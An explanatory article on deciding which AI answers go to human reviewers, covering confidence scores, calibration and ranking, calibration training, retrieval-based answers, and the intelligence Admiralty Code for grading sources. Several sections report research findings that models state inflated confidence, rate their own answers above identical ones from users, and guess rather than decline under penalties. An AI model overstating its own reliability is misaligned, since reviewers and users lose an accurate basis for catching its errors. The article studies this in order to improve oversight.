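# Grading AI outputs by source reliability instead of model confidence

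## What does it mean to route an AI output to human review?

Routing means deciding whether each AI output goes straight to the person who asked for it or to a human reviewer first. Suppose a company's AI assistant answers employees' questions from its contracts, policies and accounts. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step picks passages from these files and a language model writes an answer from them. It produces 1,000 answers a week, of which 100 are wrong. Staff have time to check 200, and nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

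The figures are invented, but the situation is common. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a month-long pilot of a company assistant with this standard design. Some of the assistant's claims did not match the documents it cited. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studies questions about company filings and assumes that people can review 20% of the answers. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, test a rule that sends a fifth of an accounting system's transactions to bookkeepers and confirms the rest automatically. UK government guidance also describes passing uncertain outputs to trained reviewers, and Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, points out that such a policy leaves open whether the procedure finds the outputs that need attention.

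### A score and a threshold

Most routing rules attach a number to each output and compare it with a cut-off. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a small model for making decisions, traces the rule to Chow (1970) and to Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017). With a score s and a threshold τ, it reads:

release the output if s ≥ τ; send it to a reviewer if s < τ.

Researchers call this selective prediction. Raising τ sends more outputs to reviewers and, if s tends to be higher for correct outputs, leaves fewer errors among those released. The rule works the same way whether s is the model's confidence, a grade for the documents behind the answer, or the answer's length in words, so very different signals can be compared on equal terms.

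Operators usually set a maximum tolerable error rate and then automate as many cases as they can within it, according to *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026). The company in the example instead starts from its review capacity. It can review 200 answers, so it must set the threshold to send the 200 lowest-scoring answers to reviewers.

When a score takes few distinct values, it is hard to send a chosen number of answers to review. Suppose the assistant attaches 95% to 600 answers, 90% to 300 and 80% to the remaining 100. One threshold sends 100 answers to review and the next sends 400. No threshold sends 200, because it treats all answers with the same score alike. To review 200, staff would have to check the 100 lowest-scoring answers and a random 100 of the 300 marked 90%. Sun and colleagues treat resolution, or how finely a score separates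 the cases, as a different property from how well it orders them, and a score can be good at one and poor at the other.

Routing also differs from a model's own "I don't know". *GLiDE* distinguishes deferral, which the operator imposes at any threshold after the model has answered, from abstention, which is an extra answer that the model learns in training. The company can accept the assistant's refusals and then route the remaining answers.

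### How to tell whether routing works

Coverage is the share of outputs that the system releases without human review, here 80%. Served error is the share of those released outputs that are wrong. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common term, selective risk. A manager of the reviewers will care just as much about the share of reviews that find an error, since the rest only confirm outputs that were already right.

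The table shows these figures for the company's week under three scores. The first is no better than picking answers at random, the second puts 60 of the 100 errors among the 200 answers that staff check, and the third is perfect.

| | Lottery | Useful score | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Errors among the 200 reviewed | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Share of reviews that find an error | 10% | 30% | 50% |
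| Errors among the 800 released | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Served error | 10% | 5% | 0% |

One formula connects the rows. If e is the error rate over all outputs, b the review budget as a share of outputs, and h the share of reviews that find an error, then

served error = (e − b × h) / (1 − b).

For the useful score, the formula gives a served error of (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.30) / 0.80 = 0.05. With e and b fixed, a higher h always means a lower served error, so the two measures rank competing signals in the same order. Even with the perfect score, only half of the reviews find an error, because there are only 100 errors to find. A modest h may therefore reflect an accurate model more than a poor score.

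Error rates also depend on their denominators. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports coverage, which it calls the "auto-clear rate", and the fraction of wrong decisions that escape review. With the useful score, 40 of the week's 100 errors escape review, so the escape rate is 40% even though the served error is 5%.

This arithmetic assumes that reviewers correct every error they are sent and introduce none. Real reviewers do neither reliably, and Sinha and Pandey list confirming a wrong output and "correcting" a right one as equally serious failures. For that reason, *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the people and the AI system together. It argues that knowing an AI agent is 80% accurate is not enough to decide whether a company can deploy it. The company also needs to know whether it can find the other 20% of cases and pass them to a person,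 and how much the checking costs. The paper's procedure searches for the cheapest review policy that reaches a required level of reliability, freezes that policy, and then tests it on cases that were not used to choose it.

### Calibration and ranking ability

Calling a confidence score trustworthy can mean that it is well calibrated or that it ranks answers well. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the answers given 80% are right. Ranking ability concerns only whether right answers tend to score above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The company's week contains 900 × 100 = 90,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A score that orders 63,000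 of those pairs correctly, with no ties, has an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Suppose the assistant instead attaches 90% confidence to every answer and gets 900 of 1,000 right. Its calibration is perfect, but all 90,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't separate errors from correct answers. Staff who sort the week's answers by confidence will find errors no better than if they chose answers at random. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a model that assigns 0.6 to everything.

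Confidence scores can also be badly calibrated but ideal for routing. Suppose the assistant attaches 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one. The answers marked 98% are never right, yet a threshold between 98% and 99% sends exactly the 100 errors to review. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Improving a model's calibration without changing that order therefore does nothing to improve the choice of which 200 answers staff should read.

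Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls ranking less interpretable and less useful for deployment, while Luo and colleagues hold that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selecting outputs well. The right priority depends largely on what the operator has fixed. An operator who has promised a maximum error rate gains a lot from calibration. If the probabilities are sound, releasing only answers scored at 0.8 or above keeps the error rate among released answers at or below 20%, without a separate test to set the threshold. An operator with 200 checks to spend needs good ranking first. Staff can then estimate the error rate among released answers by checking a random sample, though those checks also take time.

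AUROC also has a weakness here, because it averages over the whole list while reviewers see only the bottom of it. Suppose one score places 50 of the 100 errors at the very bottom and leaves the other 950 answers in random order, while a second places 450 right answers at the top and leaves the other 550 in random order. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but reviewing the lowest 200 answers would catch about 58 errors with the first score and about 36 with the second. Someone choosing between signals for a fixed budget should therefore compare the errors caught at that budget as well as the AUROC.

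### Kinds of confidence signal

Three signals are usually called model confidence. Self-reported confidence is the certainty a model states about its own output, in words or as a number, typically because the prompt asked for a figure from 0 to 100. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the words, or fragments of words, it produced. Agreement between repeated samples is the share of fresh answers to the same question that match the original. Wang, for example, draws eight fresh answers.

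Confidence signals differ in price and availability. A stated confidence number adds only a few words to the output and works with any model. Token probabilities are almost free, but Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, point out that several widely used commercial interfaces do not return them. Repeated sampling multiplies the cost of every question. Researchers can also train a small classifier on a model's activations, a method that *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses alongside stated confidence and sampling. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually lacks.

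These signals all come from the model whose answer is in question. Repeated samples may look like separate sources, but they share one model's blind spots, so Yorke does not count agreement between configurations of a single model as independent evidence that they are right. The dangerous case for any of these signals is a confident error. The high score gets the wrong answer past the threshold, and the reader quite possibly misses the error too, because there is no hedging to prompt a second look.

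### What counts as the source

The alternative is to score an output by where it came from. Intelligence services have long rated the source of a report separately from its content, as NATO members do with the two-character Admiralty Code. But for an AI output, "source" is ambiguous. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant how much notice the company must give to end a supply contract, and it answers 60 days.

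The source could be the documents behind the answer. The 60 days might come from the signed contract, an early draft, or a colleague's summary on an internal web page, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

Processing steps can also introduce errors. Software may have turned a scanned page into text, split the text into passages, retrieved some of them and condensed the result. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) describes a longer chain, in which a scraper extracts text, one model compiles it into an article, and a second model answers questions from several such articles. The claim that reaches the user depends on the original source and these three steps, and any of the four may have dropped, distorted or invented something.

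The model that wrote the answer is also a source, and an operator can judge it by its track record in the relevant domain. A model with a good record on contracts may have a poor one on tax. Raja borrows his scheme from the way Islamic hadith scholarship grades transmitters, and he calls all such sources "narrators". He identifies a model by its version and prompt, so changing either one makes it a different narrator.

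The distinction has a close counterpart in the standard vocabulary for provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it. *PROV-DM* (2013), a specification from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. Documents are entities, processing steps are activities, and the AI model fits the role of agent, the party that bears some responsibility for what happened. The specification gives track records as a reason for trust, noting that people may believe an established scientist over a new student. It also notes that if a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a passage retrieved by the search step in RAG may not have shaped the answer, so a grade based on everything retrieved may rest on documents that had no influence.

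Source reliability here means how often a source has been right before, judged apart from the claim it now makes. A source grade is a trust score for an output, computed from its provenance and the track records of the sources and steps involved. It can serve as s in the routing rule, just as a confidence score can, and it must pass the same test. If every answer in a week comes from the same documents, steps and model, every answer gets the same grade, and the grade separates right answers from wrong ones no better than the confidence score of the assistant that always reports 90%.

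### Two signals, possibly two risks

A source grade and a confidence score may measure different things. If the 60 days came from a clearly worded clause in a superseded draft, the model's confidence would probably be high, and eight repeated samples would probably agree. The error is in the document, so a source grade might catch it. If the answer instead depends on combining three clauses of the signed contract, and the model combines them wrongly, the source is still sound and only a confidence signal might drop. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAG design with a similar separation. One stage estimates whether the retrieved passages come from the correct source, and another estimates whether the final answer is consistent with them.

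How often real errors fall on one side or the other is an empirical question. The answer would help the company with 200 checks a week decide whether to sort answers by source grade, by the model's confidence, or by both, so that its staff review as many of the 100 errors as possible.

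## How well does a model's own confidence predict its errors?

The cheapest way to sort the company's 1,000 answers is to ask the assistant how sure it is of each one. Tests from 2026 suggest that these confidence scores usually help predict errors, but how much they help varies greatly between models, and between tasks for the same model.

### How researchers ask for confidence

The usual way to measure a model's confidence is to ask in the prompt for a number from 0 to 100, either along with the answer or in a second step. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares this method with two alternatives. One asks the model to choose from seven labels between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers convert to numbers. The other, called P(True), shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses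 the probability that the model assigns to the word "true", so it requires access to token probabilities.

No method is the best calibrated in every case. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that for models trained on human feedback, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, stated numbers were often better calibrated than token probabilities. Calibration improved further when the model listed several possible answers before rating them. In the six newer open-weight models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, P(True) was better calibrated than stated percentages every time. The two results do not directly conflict, because P(True) differs from the probability of the answer's own words, and the six newer models had to rate all four options of each multiple-choice question, including the three wrong ones.

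Most studies of this question report the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Many also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both, but only the Brier score also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

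### Why self-reported confidence runs high

A model generates its self-reported confidence the same way it generates the rest of its answer, by producing a likely continuation of the words so far. Nothing in that process ties a figure like "95%" to how often the model is right.

Training on human preferences then tends to raise a model's stated confidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one such reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human raters similarly marked down expressions of doubt, but they had no particular liking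 for expressions of certainty.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same response, and all the reward models it tested tended to rate the high-confidence version higher. Because the response was identical, its correctness cannot explain the difference in ratings.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried to separate the effect of this later training from that of the chat format. They tested small and large versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When the models were judged by their token probabilities, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

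The researchers also found that models rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own. They showed a model the same answer twice, once as its own earlier message and once as the user's. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with verbal labels. The effect on percentages ranged from under 2 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama to 35 points in the larger Qwen model. An operator can reduce this inflation without retraining the model by presenting the assistant's answer as the user's when asking for a rating. This helps calibration but may not change the ranking of answers by confidence.

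### What the model's activations show

A model's internal activations may predict its errors better than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They sampled 50 answers to each question to measure how often a model answered it correctly, then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts this success rate from the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction tuning, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

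A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. A cosine of 1 means the directions coincide, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has nearly separate signals for how likely it is to be right and how confident it will sound.

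The small cosine is weak evidence by itself, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. An intervention supports part of the claim more firmly. Adding a "high confidence" vector to Mistral's activations raised its average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 65% to 99%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 23%. The questions stayed the same, so stated confidence can evidently change greatly without any change in their difficulty.

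When a model rated its chances without solving the problem, the directions for confidence and accuracy were mildly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. The cosine fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated itself in the same response. Asking for the answer and the rating together saves a second call to the model, but it may make the rating less reliable.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence to specific components of two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They collected questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer with the correct one, and kept the cases in which the model was much less confident in the correct answer than in its own. By comparing activations in the two versions, they identified about 3,000 connections between components, fewer than 0.6% of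 the total, that accounted for most of the effect. Removing these connections eliminated 74–79% of the models' internal preference for high confidence numbers over low ones.

Adjusting ten components then cut ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the Llama model. These figures don't show whether the ranking improved. Both studies used small models and needed access to activations, which a company renting its model usually lacks.

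### How much current models differ

A model's calibration on one task is weak evidence of its calibration on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on distinguishing generated faces from real ones. Most of the models in its June 2026 group were overconfident, and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 87.5% confidence with 58.3% accuracy. In the July group, confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

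GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on questions that required models to work as agents. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. The paper also found that Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

The distribution of those scores matters more to reviewers than the 16-point gap. With buried evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers a confidence of 90 or more, and about 22 of them were wrong. It gave five answers a confidence between 60 and 89, and four of those were wrong. Reviewers would waste little time checking the five, but to find most of the errors they would have to search a large group of answers with scores near 98.

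*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a similarly wide spread in Brier scores on a private multiple-choice test, from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated, so operators should measure calibration again after upgrading a model.

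### Do models act on their own doubt?

A model can also handle uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this on a large set of factual questions. As *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explains, models must answer from memory, without documents or search tools. The October 2026 version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses a figure that it calls the hallucination rate and that amounts to a guessing rate:

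guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined).

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its guessing rate is 10/40, or 25%.

On this version, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's models guessed far more often on the previous version, where Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

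A model that guesses often may still answer more questions correctly than one that rarely guesses. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share at the time, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 46, against Carbon's 54. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about 22% of all questions wrong. Carbon's score and guessing rate imply that it got about 59% right and about 5% wrong. A company that releases every answer unchecked might well prefer Carbon, but Fable 5.1 could be the better choice for a company with good reviewers, provided that some signal directs them to the wrong answers.

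The guessing rate describes a model's default behaviour, but the same model might state low confidence in its guess if asked. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer. Their test, RiskEval, gives one point for a right answer and none for declining, and deducts λ points for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The prompt states the penalty, so the model has the information it needs to apply this rule.

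The models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered nearly every question even as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100. Their stated confidence barely changed either. Explicitly telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved all ten models' scores at penalties of 10 or more. Adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten still scored below 0, the score a model would get by declining every question. Gemini 3 Flash had an average confidence of 89% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50, so many of its wrong answers still passed the threshold.

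Newer models may be more consistent. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. The verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with their stated confidence more closely than their predecessors' did. But judging faithfulness is a different task from declining a risky question, and a verdict can agree with a confidence score when both are wrong. For now, an operator has good reason to collect the confidence score and apply the threshold outside the model, as the routing rule does.

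### The case for confidence

A model's confidence can differ between answers from the same source. Suppose an assistant answers 50 questions from one signed contract. Some require only a date from the first page, while others require combining several clauses. All 50 answers get the same source grade, but the confidence score can be lower for the harder questions.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Nobody had published the answers, and one model made every attempt, so a grade based on the model's record in this field would have been the same for all 87. The stated probabilities partly distinguished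 the model's successes from its failures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The selection left out problems the model thought it would probably fail to settle, which might have been the easiest to rank correctly.

Confidence is also easy to collect. The company can ask for it on the assistant's first day, before anyone knows which documents or processing steps tend to cause errors. Once staff have checked enough answers, they can correct for overconfidence by reading a stated 98% as, say, 82%. This doesn't fix the ranking if the model often gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, but the portrait study suggests that newer models also separate right from wrong judgements better. In that study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had Brier scores of 0.070 and 0.073, compared with 0.098 for the best model in the June group (lower is better).

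### Training a model to state better confidence

Developers can also train for calibration directly. The best-known method is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give its reward as

reward = z − (c − z)²,

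where c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model writes several responses to each question, each with an answer and a confidence. An automatic checker marks the answers, and the formula turns each mark and confidence into a reward. The training algorithm then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

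A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 if the model stated 90% confidence, but only 0.09 if it stated 30%. On average, the model scores best by stating its true chance of being right. If it is right 60% of the time on some kind of question, its average penalty is 0.24 when it states 60% confidence and 0.33 when it states 90%.

RLCR's weakness is that a model learns only from the confidence values it tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. They also proved that the training signal for any confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses it, so a model that nearly always gives 95% confidence gets almost no signal about 40%. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than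 on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and calculate the share q that are right. They then replace the confidence in each response with a target:

target = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × z.

If 60% of the responses to a question are right, the right ones get a confidence target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The targets still average 0.6, but the model now learns to score right and wrong responses to the same question differently. Next, the researchers draw equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence targets from all these responses, but it learns the reasoning only from the right ones, so that it does not imitate mistakes.

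The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained only on mathematics. Each figure is an average over eight tests.

| | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | General questions: AUROC | General questions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Much of the improvement in ranking did not carry over to general questions, which are closer to what the company's employees ask. On these questions, CalibSFT without the reinforcement learning lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61 while cutting calibration error (ECE) from 0.47 to 0.25, so a developer who looked only at ECE would have missed the decline in ranking.

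Luo and colleagues train a model directly to rank its right answers above its wrong ones by confidence. Their method, RLSR, pools the responses to many questions and orders them by confidence. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one an equal penalty, and the size of both rises with the answer's place in the order. In a pool of four, the sizes would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08 from the least to the most confident. After RLSR training on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 66% of its most confident tenth of answers, compared with 54% after RLCR training. RLCR gave better calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.05 against 0.24 for RLSR.

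Luo and colleagues also tested these models on medical exam questions, which the models answered correctly 57–59% of the time. The target was 75% accuracy among released answers. RLSR reached 78.9% but released only 3% of its answers, while RLCR reached 72.2% and released 1.4%. Luo and colleagues expect a stronger model to release more, and a model of this size in an unfamiliar field is a hard test. Still, with these results reviewers would have to read at least 97 of every 100 answers. Both methods also need training questions with answers that a program can check. Mathematics has many of these, but employees' questions about contracts probably include few.

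### Confidence when the answer comes from documents

With RAG, a model's confidence also depends on what the search step finds. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) gave models ten passages and varied how many contained the answer. Calibration got worse when none of the passages contained it, but the models became very well calibrated when just one did. Adding ten more unhelpful passages then made no significant difference. This is encouraging for a company with a good search step, but confidence scores are least reliable when the search has failed, which is when reviewers need them most.

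*NOVA* (2026) is less reassuring about unhelpful passages. Even irrelevant text, added to the correct passage, raised the models' confidence and harmed their calibration. When the added passage was false and contradicted the correct one, the models stated about the same confidence as when they saw the correct passage alone, and that confidence no longer tracked whether their answers were right.

A false document that nothing contradicts is harder still. Suppose the search step returns only the superseded draft of the supply contract. For the assistant's answer to be right, the document must be right and the assistant must read it correctly. Leaving aside errors that happen to cancel out,

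P(answer right) = P(document right) × P(read correctly, if the document is right).

If superseded drafts are right on such points half the time and the assistant reads clear clauses correctly 98% of the time, the answer has a 49% chance of being right. The assistant may well state 98% confidence, because that is a sound estimate of how well it read the clause and the passage doesn't show that a later version exists.

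Methods that improve confidence estimates in RAG may not close this gap. *When to Trust* (2026) presents one for systems that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Its prompts, which draw on ideas about cause and effect, consistently reduced overconfidence on two benchmarks without lowering accuracy. But both benchmarks take their correct answers from such a graph, so they cannot show whether confidence would fall if an entry were false. The design by Geissler and colleagues at least estimates the choice of source separately, though the right document can still contain false claims.

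Training can help if unreliable documents look different from reliable ones. A model could learn to lower its confidence when a page has "draft" in the header or an old date. But if a superseded contract looks exactly like the signed one, only information outside the text can distinguish them, such as the file's version history or a record of who approved it.

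## How do intelligence services grade a source and its information?

A false intelligence report can look genuine, so intelligence services record what they know about a source alongside its report. This lets a reader who has never met the source decide how far to rely on the report. One widely used method is the Admiralty Code, which gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

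### Origin and scales

The code came from the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy. Pangea Research, a website for open-source investigators, dates it to 1939. The division's director, John Godfrey, needed to evaluate many reports from ships, agents and allied services without attaching a long note to each one. Ewen Montagu, who served in naval intelligence during the war, credited him with the idea. NATO later adopted and standardised the code.

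The labels below come from the UK armed forces' 2023 intelligence doctrine, *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)*. The descriptions condense those in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024). The letter rates the source's reliability.

| Letter | Label | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubts about the source; a record of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; valid information most of the time |
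| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubts; has provided valid information before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubts; has provided valid information before |
| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a record of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

The number rates the credibility of the information, which older US Army texts call its accuracy.

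| Number | Label | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Independent sources confirm it, and it fits the other information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed, but fits the other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed, but agrees with some of the other information |
| 4 | Doubtful | Unconfirmed but possible; no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed, and other information contradicts it |
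| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

F and 6 mean that the source's reliability and the information's accuracy cannot be judged, so neither is the worst grade. A new source with no record gets an F, whereas an E requires a history of invalid information. A report graded F6 may be true. According to *JDP 2-00*, such a report still has value, but the analyst has to evaluate it without help from the grade. A database that converted the letters to numbers and put F at the bottom would wrongly rank a new source below one with a history of invalid information.

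The descriptions leave a lot to the officer's judgement. B requires valid information "most of the time" but gives no percentage, and C and D describe the same record with different amounts of doubt. If nothing else is known about a subject, a claim about it could get a 4 or a 6, though US Army guidance reserves 4 for claims that are possible but not logical.

### One report from collection to use

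Suppose a dock worker has been reporting to an intelligence officer for three years and now tells him that a cargo ship will unload missiles on Thursday night. The officer rates the source first. The service could check 40 of the dock worker's earlier reports, and 33 were right. *JDP 2-00* also tells officers to consider a human source's motivation, expertise and level of access. The dock worker works on the quay and sees most of the cargo, but the service pays him for each report, which gives him a reason to embellish. The officer gives him a B for reliability.

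The officer then sets the man's record aside and compares the claim with everything else the service knows. The port can handle such a cargo, and shipping records show that the vessel is due on Thursday, but no other source mentions missiles. The claim fits the other information but nobody has confirmed it, so he gives it a 2 and enters the report in the database as B2.

When a report comes from a radar or a camera, the letter grade depends on what the officer knows about the equipment's accuracy, according to NATO's *AJP-2.1*, a manual of intelligence procedures. *JDP 2-00* adds that officers should regularly check whether a technical source is degrading with age or an adversary is feeding it misleading signals.

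An analyst in another city, who will never meet the dock worker, later reads the report and its grade. She learns from the B2 that the source is usually right and that the claim is plausible but rests on him alone. She might ask for satellite images of the quay. The grade can rise to B1 if an intercepted phone call independently mentions the delivery. It can fall to B5 if reliable tracking data places the ship in another port. *JDP 2-00* recommends reviewing grades as new information arrives.

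The code grades only the incoming report. NATO's manual has two more scales for the analyst's own conclusions, one for probability and one for confidence. On the probability scale, "likely" means 60% to 90%. Analysts can express high confidence only when the information is good, the evidence comes from several means of collection, and a clear judgement is possible.

### Why one score is not enough

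Suppose an analyst receives a report graded A5. The source has been completely reliable in the past, but other information contradicts this claim. The source may have made an honest mistake, or an enemy service may have taken control of him. He may also be right, and the other information out of date. The analyst has good reason to ask how the source knows and to check the reports that contradict him.

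An E1 report comes from a source with a record of invalid information, but independent sources confirm what he now reports. The analyst can use the claim because of those other sources, but she should not believe his next report without similar support.

A single score would hide the difference. If A to E and 1 to 5 both became marks from 5 down to 1, then A5, B4, C3, D2 and E1 would all average 3. An analyst who saw only that average couldn't tell whether to question a trusted source, ignore an untrustworthy one, or treat the report as middling in both respects.

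Separate ratings also make the files easier to correct. Suppose the service discovers that a source it rated A has worked for the enemy since March. It can lower the letter on each of his reports since then and revise the numbers only for claims it had judged using those reports. If it had kept only a blended score, it would have to regrade all of his reports since March.

### The independence rule

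These benefits depend on the officer judging the source and the information separately. Icard quotes a NATO standard, STANAG 2511, under which the two aspects "must be considered independently of each other". NATO explains in its manual that this is meant to keep either rating from influencing the other. Without this rule, an officer who trusts the dock worker might give his claims a 2 out of habit, and A5 and E1 would almost never appear in the files.

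But a source's record should change how probable his claim is. Suppose that, before the dock worker reports anything, the other evidence gives a 10% chance that missiles are on board. Suppose also that he is right 80% of the time, both when there are missiles and when there are none. In 100 such cases, missiles are on board in 10, and he correctly reports 8 of them. In the other 90, he reports missiles by mistake 18 times. So 8 of his 26 reports of missiles are true, which means that his report raises the chance of missiles from 10% to 31%. If he had been guessing, his report would have left it at 10%.

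The calculation is shorter with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. If r is the share of cases that the source gets right, then

odds after the report = odds before the report × r / (1 − r).

Here the odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9, which is the same 31% probability. The example also shows why B5 is a sensible grade, since a usually reliable source can make an improbable claim more probable, but the claim may still be more likely false than true.

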